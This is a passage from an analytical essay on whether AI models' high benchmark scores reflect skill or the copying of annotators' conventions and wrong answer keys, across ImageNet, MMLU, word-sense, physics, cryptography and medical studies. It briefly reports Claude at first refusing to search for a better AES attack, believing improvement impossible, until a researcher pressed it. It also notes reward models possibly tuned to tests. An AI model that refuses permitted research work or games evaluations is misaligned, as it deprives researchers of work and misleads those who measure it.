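Such suggestions can make a large difference. Kisel and colleagues had annotators recheck 2,972 images whose original labels had been rejected in the first round of relabeling. The annotators saw four suggestions in random order, without knowing that one came from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from 34% to 55%. Some of this rise surely came from correcting real mistakes, but nobody rechecked the same images without suggestions, so the suggestions may also have swayed the annotators. Across all 31,250 images in that study, the rise would add about 2 points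 to GPT-4o's score.

But the results were already unequal before annotators saw any of these answers. In the first round of labels, 1,894 images had a single valid label that differed from the original one. Four of the five multimodal language models scored 37% to 39% on these images, while the three ImageNet-trained classifiers scored 27% to 29%. The fifth multimodal model, PaliGemma 2, scored 25%, but it was also by far the weakest on the other images.

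Relabeling by a wildlife expert had a similar effect. On 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets, the expert rejected 30% of the original labels. Switching to the expert's labels raised the scores of SigLIP and similar zero-shot models by 18 to 24 points, and those of models that used ImageNet's labels by 5 to 9. GPT-4o gained 20 points, but another multimodal language model gained only 3. The zero-shot models' larger gains may come partly from the class names, since the researchers had renamed "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret" to fit the pictures, and only the zero-shot models used the names.

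Older relabellings are also useful because they predate multimodal language models. EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 19 or 20 points on the original labels, and how much that lead shrinks depends a great deal on who redid the labels. It falls to 10.9 points on the labels from Tsipras and colleagues and to 13.9 on those from Beyer and colleagues, but only to 18.1 on those from Shankar and colleagues. The images differ slightly because each team left out those without a valid label. Shankar and colleagues had studied how ImageNet uses its classes, and they rejected far fewer of the original labels. They also reviewed only answers given by ImageNet models, so a valid answer that none of those models gave counts as wrong.

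### When the correction is the mistake

Relabellers make mistakes too. When a team wrongly rejects an original label, a model trained on the original labels that gave the same answer appears to have copied an error, even though it was right. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues found that more than one study had reviewed 57% of the validation images, but only 33% of all validation images had received the same labels in each of those studies. The studies therefore disagreed on about two fifths of the images they shared.

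One safeguard is to have one team choose the images and another decide which answers are right. Volkov and colleagues published the scores needed to do this. The table shows EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4, in points, on images that the earlier team gave a single label. "Kept" means that this label matched the original, and "replaced" means that it did not.

| Team that chose the images | Labels replaced | Own labels: kept | Own labels: replaced | Volkov's labels: kept | Volkov's labels: replaced |
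|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 3,583 | 15.2 | −7.1 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 1,327 | 15.0 | −12.9 | 12.4 | 18.4 |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 1,398 | 26.8 | −1.0 | 20.3 | 5.4 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 388 | 18.5 | −2.8 | 14.2 | 6.4 |

EVA-02's lead disappears on the images where a team replaced the original label, if that team's own labels are used for scoring. The lead returns in full on the images chosen by Beyer and colleagues and by Tsipras and colleagues when they are scored with Volkov and colleagues' labels. Many of the first two teams' replacement labels were probably mistaken or incomplete, since both teams relied on annotators without special training, and Volkov and colleagues also accept several answers for some of the images.

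EVA-02's lead still shrinks by more than half on the other two sets. Their new labels are probably more reliable, because Shankar and colleagues had trained for the task, and Northcutt and colleagues replaced a label only when both a model and most of the workers had rejected it. The smaller set has only 388 images, so its margin of error is several points either way. But EVA-02 stays ahead on both sets, so it also seems to be better than GPT-5.4 at recognising what is in these pictures.

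## Do language models repeat wrong answer keys?

On ImageNet, the best label-trained classifier repeated at least a third of the wrong labels. Zero-shot language models may also have learned public answer keys in training. A model that only recalls a key should repeat the key's errors, so its score should fall when its answers are graded against a corrected key.

A model's score can rise after an answer key is corrected even if the model gives many of the old wrong answers. For example, a model that gave the new answer on 60 of 100 corrected questions and the old one on the other 40 would gain points, although it would still match the wrong key on 40% of them.

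### Twelve models against the MMLU key

In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key, on 69 questions. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other experts chose a different answer.

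One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). The keyed answer is that both fall. All 12 models gave the textbook answer, that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP doesn't change because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found 34 of the 63 errors. Gema, Leang and colleagues describe the review in *Are We Done with MMLU?*. Fourteen experts re-annotated 3,000 questions and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. Some of MMLU's errors are copying mistakes, where the source gives the answer as B and MMLU lists C. Like BoolQ's shower-gel label, these mistakes follow no rule that a model could learn from other questions.

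The 63 unanimous rejections show that none of the 12 models was reciting the key on those questions, but not how often models repeat a wrong key. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison, and the models unanimously rejected only 34 of the 85 original keys. A single model breaks unanimity if it gives the key or any answer different from the others'. If each model independently repeated a wrong key 7% of the time, at least one of the 12 would do so on 58% of the questions, which is close to the 51 of 85 (60%) that the unanimity test missed. But the count would be the same if all 12 models had repeated the wrong key on all 51, or if they had split between other options. Each model's wrong-key agreement on the 85 questions could therefore be anywhere from zero to 60%.

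Signals subtler than unanimity also miss many errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for flawed questions using the probabilities that models assign to each option. Among 373 MMLU questions that MMLU-Redux had also reviewed, its signals identified two to four of the nine known flaws.

### Rescoring a test of word senses

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, give the counts that the MMLU figures lack. They tested models on choosing which WordNet sense a word has in a given sentence. In one sentence, American companies win stakes in "just two of the 10 auctioned fields". The gold label for "fields" was cleared and usually enclosed land, but the right sense is an area with something valuable underground, such as an oil field.

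The test has 4,917 items, and a linguist had already corrected its labels once, in 2022. Philippov and colleagues had eight variants of GPT-5.5 answer every item, and sent an item to review if at least six of them disputed its label. Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each of the 363 disputed items. They didn't see the existing label or any model's choice, although the interface highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the automatic systems had found plausible. A sense chosen by at least two of the lexicographers became the label, which changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. Philippov and colleagues removed the other 56 items, on which no two lexicographers agreed.

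The table shows how the same answers score under the original labels, the 2022 labels and the new ones. The last two columns cover only the 211 changed labels.

| System | Original | 2022 | New | Gave the new label | Gave the old label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 190 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 177 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | – | – |
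| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 113 | 79 |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% | 95 | 79 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% | – | – |

The first three are language models that chose from the listed senses and definitions. (Claude Opus 4.8 answered the 6% of items that Fable 5's safety filter blocked.) The last three are specialised systems trained on other texts that people had labelled with word senses.

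SANDWiCH's results match the prediction for a system that copies labels. It had the highest score in the table on the original labels, lost points with each of the two corrections, and ended about ten points behind the language models. ConSeC and BEM gained a little, but each had given the old, wrong label on 37% of the changed items, compared with 8% for Claude Fable 5 and 2% for GPT-5.5.

In an earlier study that Philippov and colleagues cite, an expert scored 91.25% against the 2022 labels on 400 random items. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored less than a point higher than the expert on those labels, which is well within the margin of error for 400 items. Correcting the labels raised the models' scores by about three or four points, so they had not matched the expert by repeating those 211 mistakes. The expert's score might have risen just as much, but Philippov and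 colleagues did not recalculate it.

Philippov and colleagues also use the changed labels to check for memorisation. The original and 2022 labels were public before GPT-5.5's release, so a model that reproduced them should have lost points on the items whose label changed. But GPT-5.5 gained 190 items and lost 5. It can't have memorised the new labels, because they didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. Philippov and colleagues call this evidence rather than proof, because it doesn't test whether a model has memorised correct usage of the words.

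The check is weaker for GPT-5.5, because an item reached the lexicographers only if most GPT-5.5 variants had rejected its label. The model was therefore almost bound to lose very few items, and any wrong label it had memorised would have stayed in the test unnoticed. Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection, so its result is fairer, and its 17 losses are still few. But 8% probably underestimates how often it repeats wrong labels in general, because language models tend to reject the same ones.

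The 2022 correction provides a second check, since no modern language model helped choose which labels to change. It raised the scores of the three leading models by 6.3 to 6.9 points, compared with 2.4 for ConSeC and 2.7 for BEM. However, the corrected labels had been public for years, so a model could have learned them. Because the two corrections have different weaknesses but give the same result, it is unlikely that the language models got most of their scores by recalling published labels.

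### What the older systems had learned

The 37% for ConSeC and BEM could reflect ordinary mistakes rather than learned habits, since a wrong label is often tempting. Philippov and colleagues tested this by changing the training labels. These systems are usually trained on SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled 226,036 words with WordNet senses. GPT-5.5 relabelled all of them, and its labels differed from the originals for 21% of the words overall and 30% of the verbs. The researchers then retrained ConSeC, BEM and a similar system, ESCHER, on the new labels and changed nothing else.

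All three gained 2.4 to 3.4 points on the standard test with its original labels, and 5.3 to 6.2 points with the 2022 labels. People had assigned both sets of test labels without GPT-5.5's help, so learning GPT-5.5's quirks alone would not be expected to raise the scores. The gains were only slightly smaller when Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, did the relabelling.

GPT-5.5 might still have copied a convention that the test's annotators also followed. The most likely one is defaulting to the first sense listed in WordNet, which is usually the most common. If GPT-5.5 did this, the new training labels should contain more first senses, and the retrained systems should improve mainly on items whose gold label is the first sense.

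The share of first senses in SemCor instead fell from 73.7% to 68.1%. The systems retrained on GPT-5.5's labels gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on items whose gold label was one of the less common senses and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest. Some of this trade-off would occur in any system that chose the first sense less often, since it would do better where the first sense is wrong and worse where it is right. But the gains clearly outweighed the losses, even on the original labels.

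SemCor's annotators thus seem to have chosen the first sense too readily, and the older systems learned to do the same. A learned convention raises a score only when the test's annotators share it. The test's labels followed this one less closely, so it lowered the systems' benchmark scores.

### Models that are wrong together

Even lexicographers often disagree about fine distinctions between senses. On the 363 disputed items, all three lexicographers chose the same sense only 35.5% of the time (kappa 0.537). Philippov and colleagues, most of whom work for the dictionary company Glite, also scored the choices with the company's coarser list, which merges senses that learners don't need to tell apart. With that list, all three agreed 63.1% of the time (kappa 0.740).

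The next table gives the average kappa between pairs on the 307 items that kept a label. The models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

| Pair | Fine senses | Coarse senses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| A lexicographer and a model | 0.549 | 0.812 |
| Two models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

On coarse senses, a model agreed with the lexicographers about as well as the lexicographers agreed with one another. This also held under three public groupings of senses, though the models compared slightly less well there. On fine senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers significantly less than the lexicographers agreed with one another.

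Pairs of models agreed with each other far more than either model did with an expert. This alone doesn't prove shared errors, because two models that were always right would agree perfectly even if the experts were inconsistent. But these models matched the lexicographers' fine labels on only about 66% of the 307 items, while pairs of models gave the same answer on at least 79%. Even if both models in a pair matched the labels on exactly the same items, they must have agreed on a sense the lexicographers rejected on at least 13% of the items. The rate would be much lower on ordinary items, since these were selected because GPT-5.5 dissented.

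In one such case, a sentence mentions a 180-page "negotiation text". The 2022 label defines "negotiation" here as a discussion intended to produce an agreement, and all three models chose that sense. The three lexicographers all chose the activity or business of negotiating. So all three models do sometimes repeat the same rejected label, although this one is not a serious error, and Glite's coarse list merges the two senses.

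Other tests show similar overlap. On MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both chose an answer that differed from the key, they chose the same one 64% to 74% of the time. The figure was 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Some of these shared answers may be right, since the key can be wrong. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 failed 73% of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 failed, compared with 28% of all puzzles, but differences in difficulty would produce that pattern even if the models shared no misunderstanding. Models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA still disagree on many questions, according to *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026).

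Shared errors determine how much a unanimous verdict against a key is worth. Let *e* be the share of keys that are wrong, *u* the chance that all the models reject a wrong key together, and *m* the chance that they all reject a right one together. Then the probability that a unanimously rejected key is wrong is

*eu* / (*eu* + (1 − *e*)*m*)

In Yue and Vance's comparison, *u* was about 40%. The models rejected at most six of more than 5,000 right keys, even if all six unresolved keys were right, so *m* was no more than about 0.1%. If 5% of keys were wrong, a unanimous rejection would be correct about 95% of the time. If *m* were 2%, it would be correct only about half the time.

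On harder tests and with weaker models, *m* can be much larger. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) generated eight answers to each medical exam question. When all eight agreed, they contradicted the key 13% of the time on MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam, and 79% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA. All eight answers agreed with each other and contradicted the key on about 23% of all MedXpertQA questions, and it is unlikely that so many of its keys are wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) warns that models may share gaps in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. It reports a hand check of three disputed GPQA questions, which found independent support for a wrong key in only one.

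### When models choose which keys to check

Reviewing every key takes a lot of work. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, according to Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, which describes statistics that pick out suspicious items for experts to review. Letting models choose the items saves much of that work, but it biases any estimate of how often those models repeat wrong keys.

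Checking only the answer keys that differ from a model's answers can inflate its score. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 100 wrong keys, and a model gives the right answer on 70 of those questions and repeats the wrong key on 30. Correcting all 100 keys would raise its score by 4 points. If reviewers check only the keys that differ from its answers, they correct 70 and miss the 30 it repeats, so its score rises by 7 points and its measured wrong-key agreement is zero. A second model that is equally good but repeats wrong keys independently of the first would typically be right on 49 of the 70 corrected questions and have repeated the old key on 21. It would gain only 2.8 points, which puts it 4.2 points behind the first model.

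In the word-sense study, GPT-5.5 was used to choose the items and gained most from the new labels, at 3.8 points. Claude Fable 5 gained 3.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.8, so a bias towards GPT-5.5 can explain only a small part of its gain. A bias towards language models in general is harder to exclude. Philippov and colleagues report that, for only 16 of the 4,554 unreviewed labels, all five model families not used in the selection gave answers that conflicted with the label. Those 16 would not include a wrong label that matches most models' answers, and they acknowledge that only an expert audit of a random sample could find such an error.

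The study also shows why experts should make the final decision on each label. They upheld the old label on 96 of the 307 items, nearly a third. The published scores imply that GPT-5.5 gave the upheld label on only about 13 of those 96 items, and Claude Fable 5 on about 32. If the researchers had adopted GPT-5.5's answers, they would have corrected most of the 211 bad labels but also replaced more than 80 correct ones with wrong answers.

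The results were worse in a case outside benchmarks, a widely shared analysis in which Claude Opus 5.5 listed 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) says that many of these are the model's own errors. An astrophysicist who looked at a few found, for example, that one paper had evidence for its claim that simulations agreed with observations, though the claim was perhaps generous.

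Models also helped check Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), outside experts assessed each question, and several frontier models attempted it eight times to show where their answers conflicted with the key. Models could also propose repairs, but experts made the final decisions. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the checked version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

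If the models had been reciting HLE's keys, correcting the wrong ones should have lowered their scores. However, many of the questions changed along with their keys, and a clear question is easier than a muddled one, so the change in scores doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the keys. The same caution applies to larger gains in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists repaired or excluded flawed questions, after which GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE's physics questions. Excluding questions that a model fails raises its score automatically. The physicists were also trying to separate the model's real errors from faults in the benchmark, so they were more likely to find undeserved penalties than points the model got by matching a wrong key.

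*From Small to Large* examined medical questions that all 12 models missed, looking for patterns among those where at least eight models chose the same answer other than the key. Because no model matched the key on these questions, they can't show whether models repeat wrong keys. The paper's test for memorised questions gives some indirect evidence. The models' accuracy held up on questions that they couldn't reconstruct from the answer options, which suggests that their scores don't depend mainly on memory. But the paper acknowledges that a model may fail to reconstruct a question it has seen, and the test doesn't single out questions with wrong keys.

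### One model that does repeat wrong labels

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for individual models that agree with wrong labels unusually often. They tested 114 models on seven benchmarks. Three have factual multiple-choice questions, and four ask which reply to a user's request is best. Land and Bikel describe the chance that a model matches the label of an item as

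*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

*θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The chance of matching the label is close to *c* for a very weak model and to *d* for a very strong one. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If *d* = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the label, which suggests that the label is wrong.

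Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels according to GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several strong models. Some of the errors came from mechanical rules. For example, RM-Bench pairs a terse reply with a detailed one that contains a planted flaw, and always labels the terse one as better, even when the missing detail matters more than the flaw. A model could learn this rule like any other label convention.

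One reward model may have repeated wrong answer keys. Reward models are trained to predict which replies people prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Its developers trained it on 40 million comparisons from public preference datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. Alternatively, they may have tuned it towards these tests. Land and Bikel can't tell which explanation is right. On the factual questions, reward models were no more likely than other models to agree with wrong labels.

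The method looks for labels that strong models reject, so it can't show that strong models in general rarely agree with wrong keys. The gap between Skywork and its peers is more informative because they were tested on the same items. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items on which every language model gave the same answer, nearly always the one in the key. Comparing models with one another would not reveal any wrong keys among those items.

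## Do models beat humans where no annotator decides the answer?

Every comparison so far has depended on people to decide which answers are right, and people who correct a benchmark can share its annotators' habits. Some results don't depend on anyone's opinion. A computer can check each step of a proof, an attack on a cipher either recovers the secret key or fails, and the vote count shows whether an election forecast was right.

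Copying annotators can't raise a score on tasks like these. If the check is reliable, no gold labels are wrong, so the earlier formula for a score reduces to the model's accuracy. A model may still have picked up human habits in training, but they raise its score only when they lead to right answers. For example, a forecasting model that shares pundits' misplaced confidence in a candidate loses points for it.

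### Proofs that a computer checks

In a formal proof, every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is one of the programs used for this.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids have more products, but the determinant still differs only in subtracting half of them. A computer can find the determinant of an *n* by *n* grid in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of *n*. VP ≠ VNP means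 that no method built from additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent.

According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Anthropic's paper shows that the permanent requires at least 2<sup>*δ*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup></sup> steps for large *n*, where *δ* is a positive constant. This bound exceeds any fixed power *n<sup>k</sup>* = 2<sup>*k* log *n*</sup> once *δ*(log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup> is greater than *k*, which is true for large enough *n*.

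The model had no earlier proof to copy. One long-running research programme had approached the problem through algebraic geometry, but Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. It splits the problem into two cases and settles each with a known kind of argument. The model therefore used methods people had developed, but not that programme's approach. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *Two Major AI Companies Publish Proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the Same Day*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that OpenAI's proof shares some ideas with Anthropic's but differs in key steps.

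People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the paper's description of it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

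OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though Xena points out that OpenAI never claimed it did. Checking a statement can also be a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, takes around 5,600 lines of definitions just to state in Lean. The statement of VP ≠ VNP should be much easier to check, since Fortnow defines both classes in two short paragraphs.

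### Attacks that run

HAWK is a method of signing digital messages, designed to be secure even against quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice.

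Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure would allow an attack, and the model found one. The expected computation needed to recover a key from HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical. Leiden University, which had helped design HAWK, announced the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

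Anyone can test such an attack by choosing a secret key at random and checking whether the program recovers it. Because the key is random, a model can't recover it from patterns in how people usually answer.

The same Anthropic project produced a result that is harder to check. AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, scrambles a message in 10 rounds, and cryptographers often study weakened versions with fewer. In a week, Claude found an attack on a 7-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Nobody can run the attack to check it, because it requires 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker. Two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

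At first, Claude refused to look for a better attack on AES because it considered improvement impossible. Presumably it had learned this view from cryptographers. If a benchmark had included the question of whether the attack could be improved, with expert opinion as the answer key, Claude's first response might well have been marked correct. It made progress only after a researcher told it to keep looking.

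### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Companies choose which proofs and attacks to publish, so these successes show what models can do but not how often they succeed. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked experts in theoretical physics for problems whose answers were unpublished, easy to verify and hard to guess. The 50 problems require new calculations with known techniques and are not important open questions. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less.

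Many contributors changed a problem from one of their recent papers so that the published answer no longer applied. One of these problems moves a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Two of the weaker models used the paper's formulas for five dimensions and got the problem wrong, so copying the experts' published work lowered the models' scores.

Physicists often give an answer as a formula, which they can write in many equivalent ways. Chandra and colleagues added specific values to the problems so that the answers became numbers, because they thought that using a language model to judge whether two formulas matched would introduce errors of its own. For example, they added a particle mass, a speed and several other quantities to a question about how often hypothetical particles called axions turn into light.

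OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 with access and 25 without. Each model took the test only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

Several more of Astra's answers initially seemed wrong. When the experts re-examined these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra was more accurate on these problems than the experts' first solutions, even though the experts had written the problems in their own specialties. Sous also found faults in the answer keys of older physics benchmarks. No separate group of physicists took the test, so it has no human baseline in the usual sense.

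The experts rechecked problems because Astra disagreed with their answers, so they would have missed any error that Astra shared. Two solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but some of the experts had used AI tools when solving their problems, which makes a shared error somewhat more likely.

Conventions still played some part. Two prompts left a choice of convention open, and the researchers accepted the models' choices. The only problem that no model solved was also the one most like guessing what an annotator had in mind. Solvers had to find the equation behind a given curve. The solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt, and Chandra and colleagues admit that whoever set the problem had information that the solver lacked.

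*PHYRD* (2026), which introduces another physics benchmark, warns that numerical agreement alone doesn't make an analytical argument valid. TheoPhysEval therefore shows that Astra is excellent at reaching right answers, but not that its reasoning was sound every time.

### What carries over to annotated benchmarks

These results show that a model trained on human writing can do better than the people who wrote it. In mathematics, cryptography and theoretical physics, models have produced correct answers that no person had written down, and some that contradicted the experts. This makes skill a more plausible explanation for the same models' other high scores.

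These results can't show that a particular above-human score on an annotated dataset reflects skill. The 93.1% on SNLI came in 2021 from a label-trained model that nobody would expect to prove a theorem. Even a model that can prove VP ≠ VNP can't deduce whether SNLI's annotators took the sentences about the Atlantic and the Pacific to describe one boat or two. It has to know or guess their convention, and the disputed margins are only a few points.

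Research also involves judgments that no program can check. Chandra and colleagues have observed that AI agents proposing new physics problems often focus on details that physicists find uninteresting. The researchers call this a difference in "taste" and say they can't quantify it. A benchmark for taste would need graders, who have their own conventions.

### When graders decide

On a preference benchmark, people or models compare two replies and choose the better one. Suppose that two chatbots are equally good, but graders choose the longer reply 60% of the time. A chatbot that always writes more than its rival will win 60% of the comparisons. On the Elo scale, which chess players and some chatbot leaderboards use, this is a lead of

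400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 70 points

These numbers are invented, but a chatbot has ample opportunity to learn such a preference, because developers train chatbots with reward models. A model trained on SNLI learns the annotators' habits as a side effect of learning the task, whereas a reward model is trained to predict graders' choices. That training can't separate the graders' preference for correct replies from their preference for long or confident ones. Skywork's reward model, which agreed with wrong preference labels far more often than comparable models did, may have learned graders' habits in this way.

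A rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain, leaves graders less room for personal taste. *PhysMaster* (2025), a paper about an AI system for physics research, includes instructions for a grader to compare an answer strictly with a rubric, count a task as correct only if the answer satisfies every item, and give a score out of 100 to two decimal places. A score this precise can still be wrong if the rubric omits a valid approach or requires an unnecessary step. Graders can also apply the same rubric more or less strictly. For example, four AI judges gave essays and chatbot replies lower marks than people did.

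Using a model as the judge can favour other models. On the disputed word senses, language models agreed with one another more than with the lexicographers, so if one of those models had supplied the gold labels, the others would on average have outscored the lexicographers.

The table places common types of benchmark on a rough scale, from those with the least room for convention to those with the most.

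| What decides the score | Example | Where a convention can enter |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker | VP ≠ VNP | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| A running program | Recovering a HAWK key | For coding tasks, unstated requirements in the tests |
| A later event | Forecasting an election | How the question defines the event |
| A calculated answer | TheoPhysEval, GSM8K | Units, definitions and errors in the reference solution |
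| An exam key | MMLU | Cues in the options and wrong keys |
| Annotators' labels | SNLI, ImageNet | Any habit that the annotators share |
| A rubric | Essay marking | What the rubric leaves out, and how strictly graders apply it |
| Graders' preferences | Comparing chatbot replies | Length, tone, style and anything else that graders like |

The order of the table isn't fixed. A rubric used only to check whether an accountant's total is correct belongs near the calculated answers, while annotators who label sarcasm may have as much freedom as people who compare chatbots. Conventions could greatly affect scores on the tests low in the table, but a model might still win a preference test because its replies are better.

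### Are AI systems better than doctors?

In an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that for cognitive work such as diagnosis, AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, objected. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that some of the studies behind the claim were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that others contradicted it (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*).

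Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla co-wrote the essay and the AMA represents physicians, whom AI might replace. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the AMA and five specialty societies objected again in October, saying that describing AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise. Their complaint about respect may be fair, but it isn't evidence about accuracy.

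*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, by the physician Robert Wachter (2026), includes a reply in which two of the essay's authors defend their evidence. They cite a study in which expert physicians rated how well Google's AI system AMIE and human doctors questioned actors playing patients. For drawing out the patient's complaint, 97% of AMIE's ratings were favourable, compared with 50% of the doctors'. For taking a family history, the figures were 50% and 21%.

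In these ratings, experts preferred AMIE's questioning by a wide margin. But experts may rate a thorough interview highly even if the extra questions don't change the diagnosis, and because the patients were actors, there were no health outcomes to measure.

The reply also cites a study of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor who could read that recommendation then saw the patient and made their own. The doctors' recommendations were judged worse than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a critique of what appears to be the same study, points out that it covered only simple complaints and that the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The physicians who judged the recommendations were also not blinded. Using real patients answers Whyte's objection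 to simulations, but physicians' opinions still determined the score.

Doctors could score lower than a model even when other doctors set the standard, because a model that knows the medical guidelines thoroughly could agree with expert graders more often than a busy doctor does. Similarly, individual SNLI annotators match the majority label only 89% of the time. The model's advantage is real wherever the guidelines are right. For example, Wachter's correspondents cite studies in which 15% to 35% of older Americans living outside institutions had prescriptions for drugs classified as inappropriate at their age on an official list, and software can check every prescription against such a list.

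Scores also depend on who describes the case. Wachter had cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople prompted it than when it received a prepared description. According to the reply, though, these laypeople were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and one of them turned "the worst headache of their life" into a bad headache. If so, the study underestimates what AI can do with real patients, but tests with prepared descriptions may well overestimate it.

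Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urges caution because of medicine's long experience with measuring quality. He cites Donabedian's triad, a standard scheme that separates the structure, process and outcome of care. Expert ratings of an interview or a recommendation measure the process. The essay compares doctors to human drivers, whom it considers more dangerous than Waymo's driverless cars, but the comparison between drivers and Waymo rests on what happened on the road. The medical equivalent would be to assign patients at random to AI or to a doctor and count the deaths, complications and missed diagnoses that follow.

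## When is following the convention part of the task?

Some of what a model learns from annotators' habits is knowledge the task requires, not an unfair advantage over people. Whether a bone is broken doesn't depend on what radiologists call it, but a 17-year-old is a minor only because a legislature set the age of majority at 18. A model that learned this cutoff by matching lawyers' labels has still learned some law.

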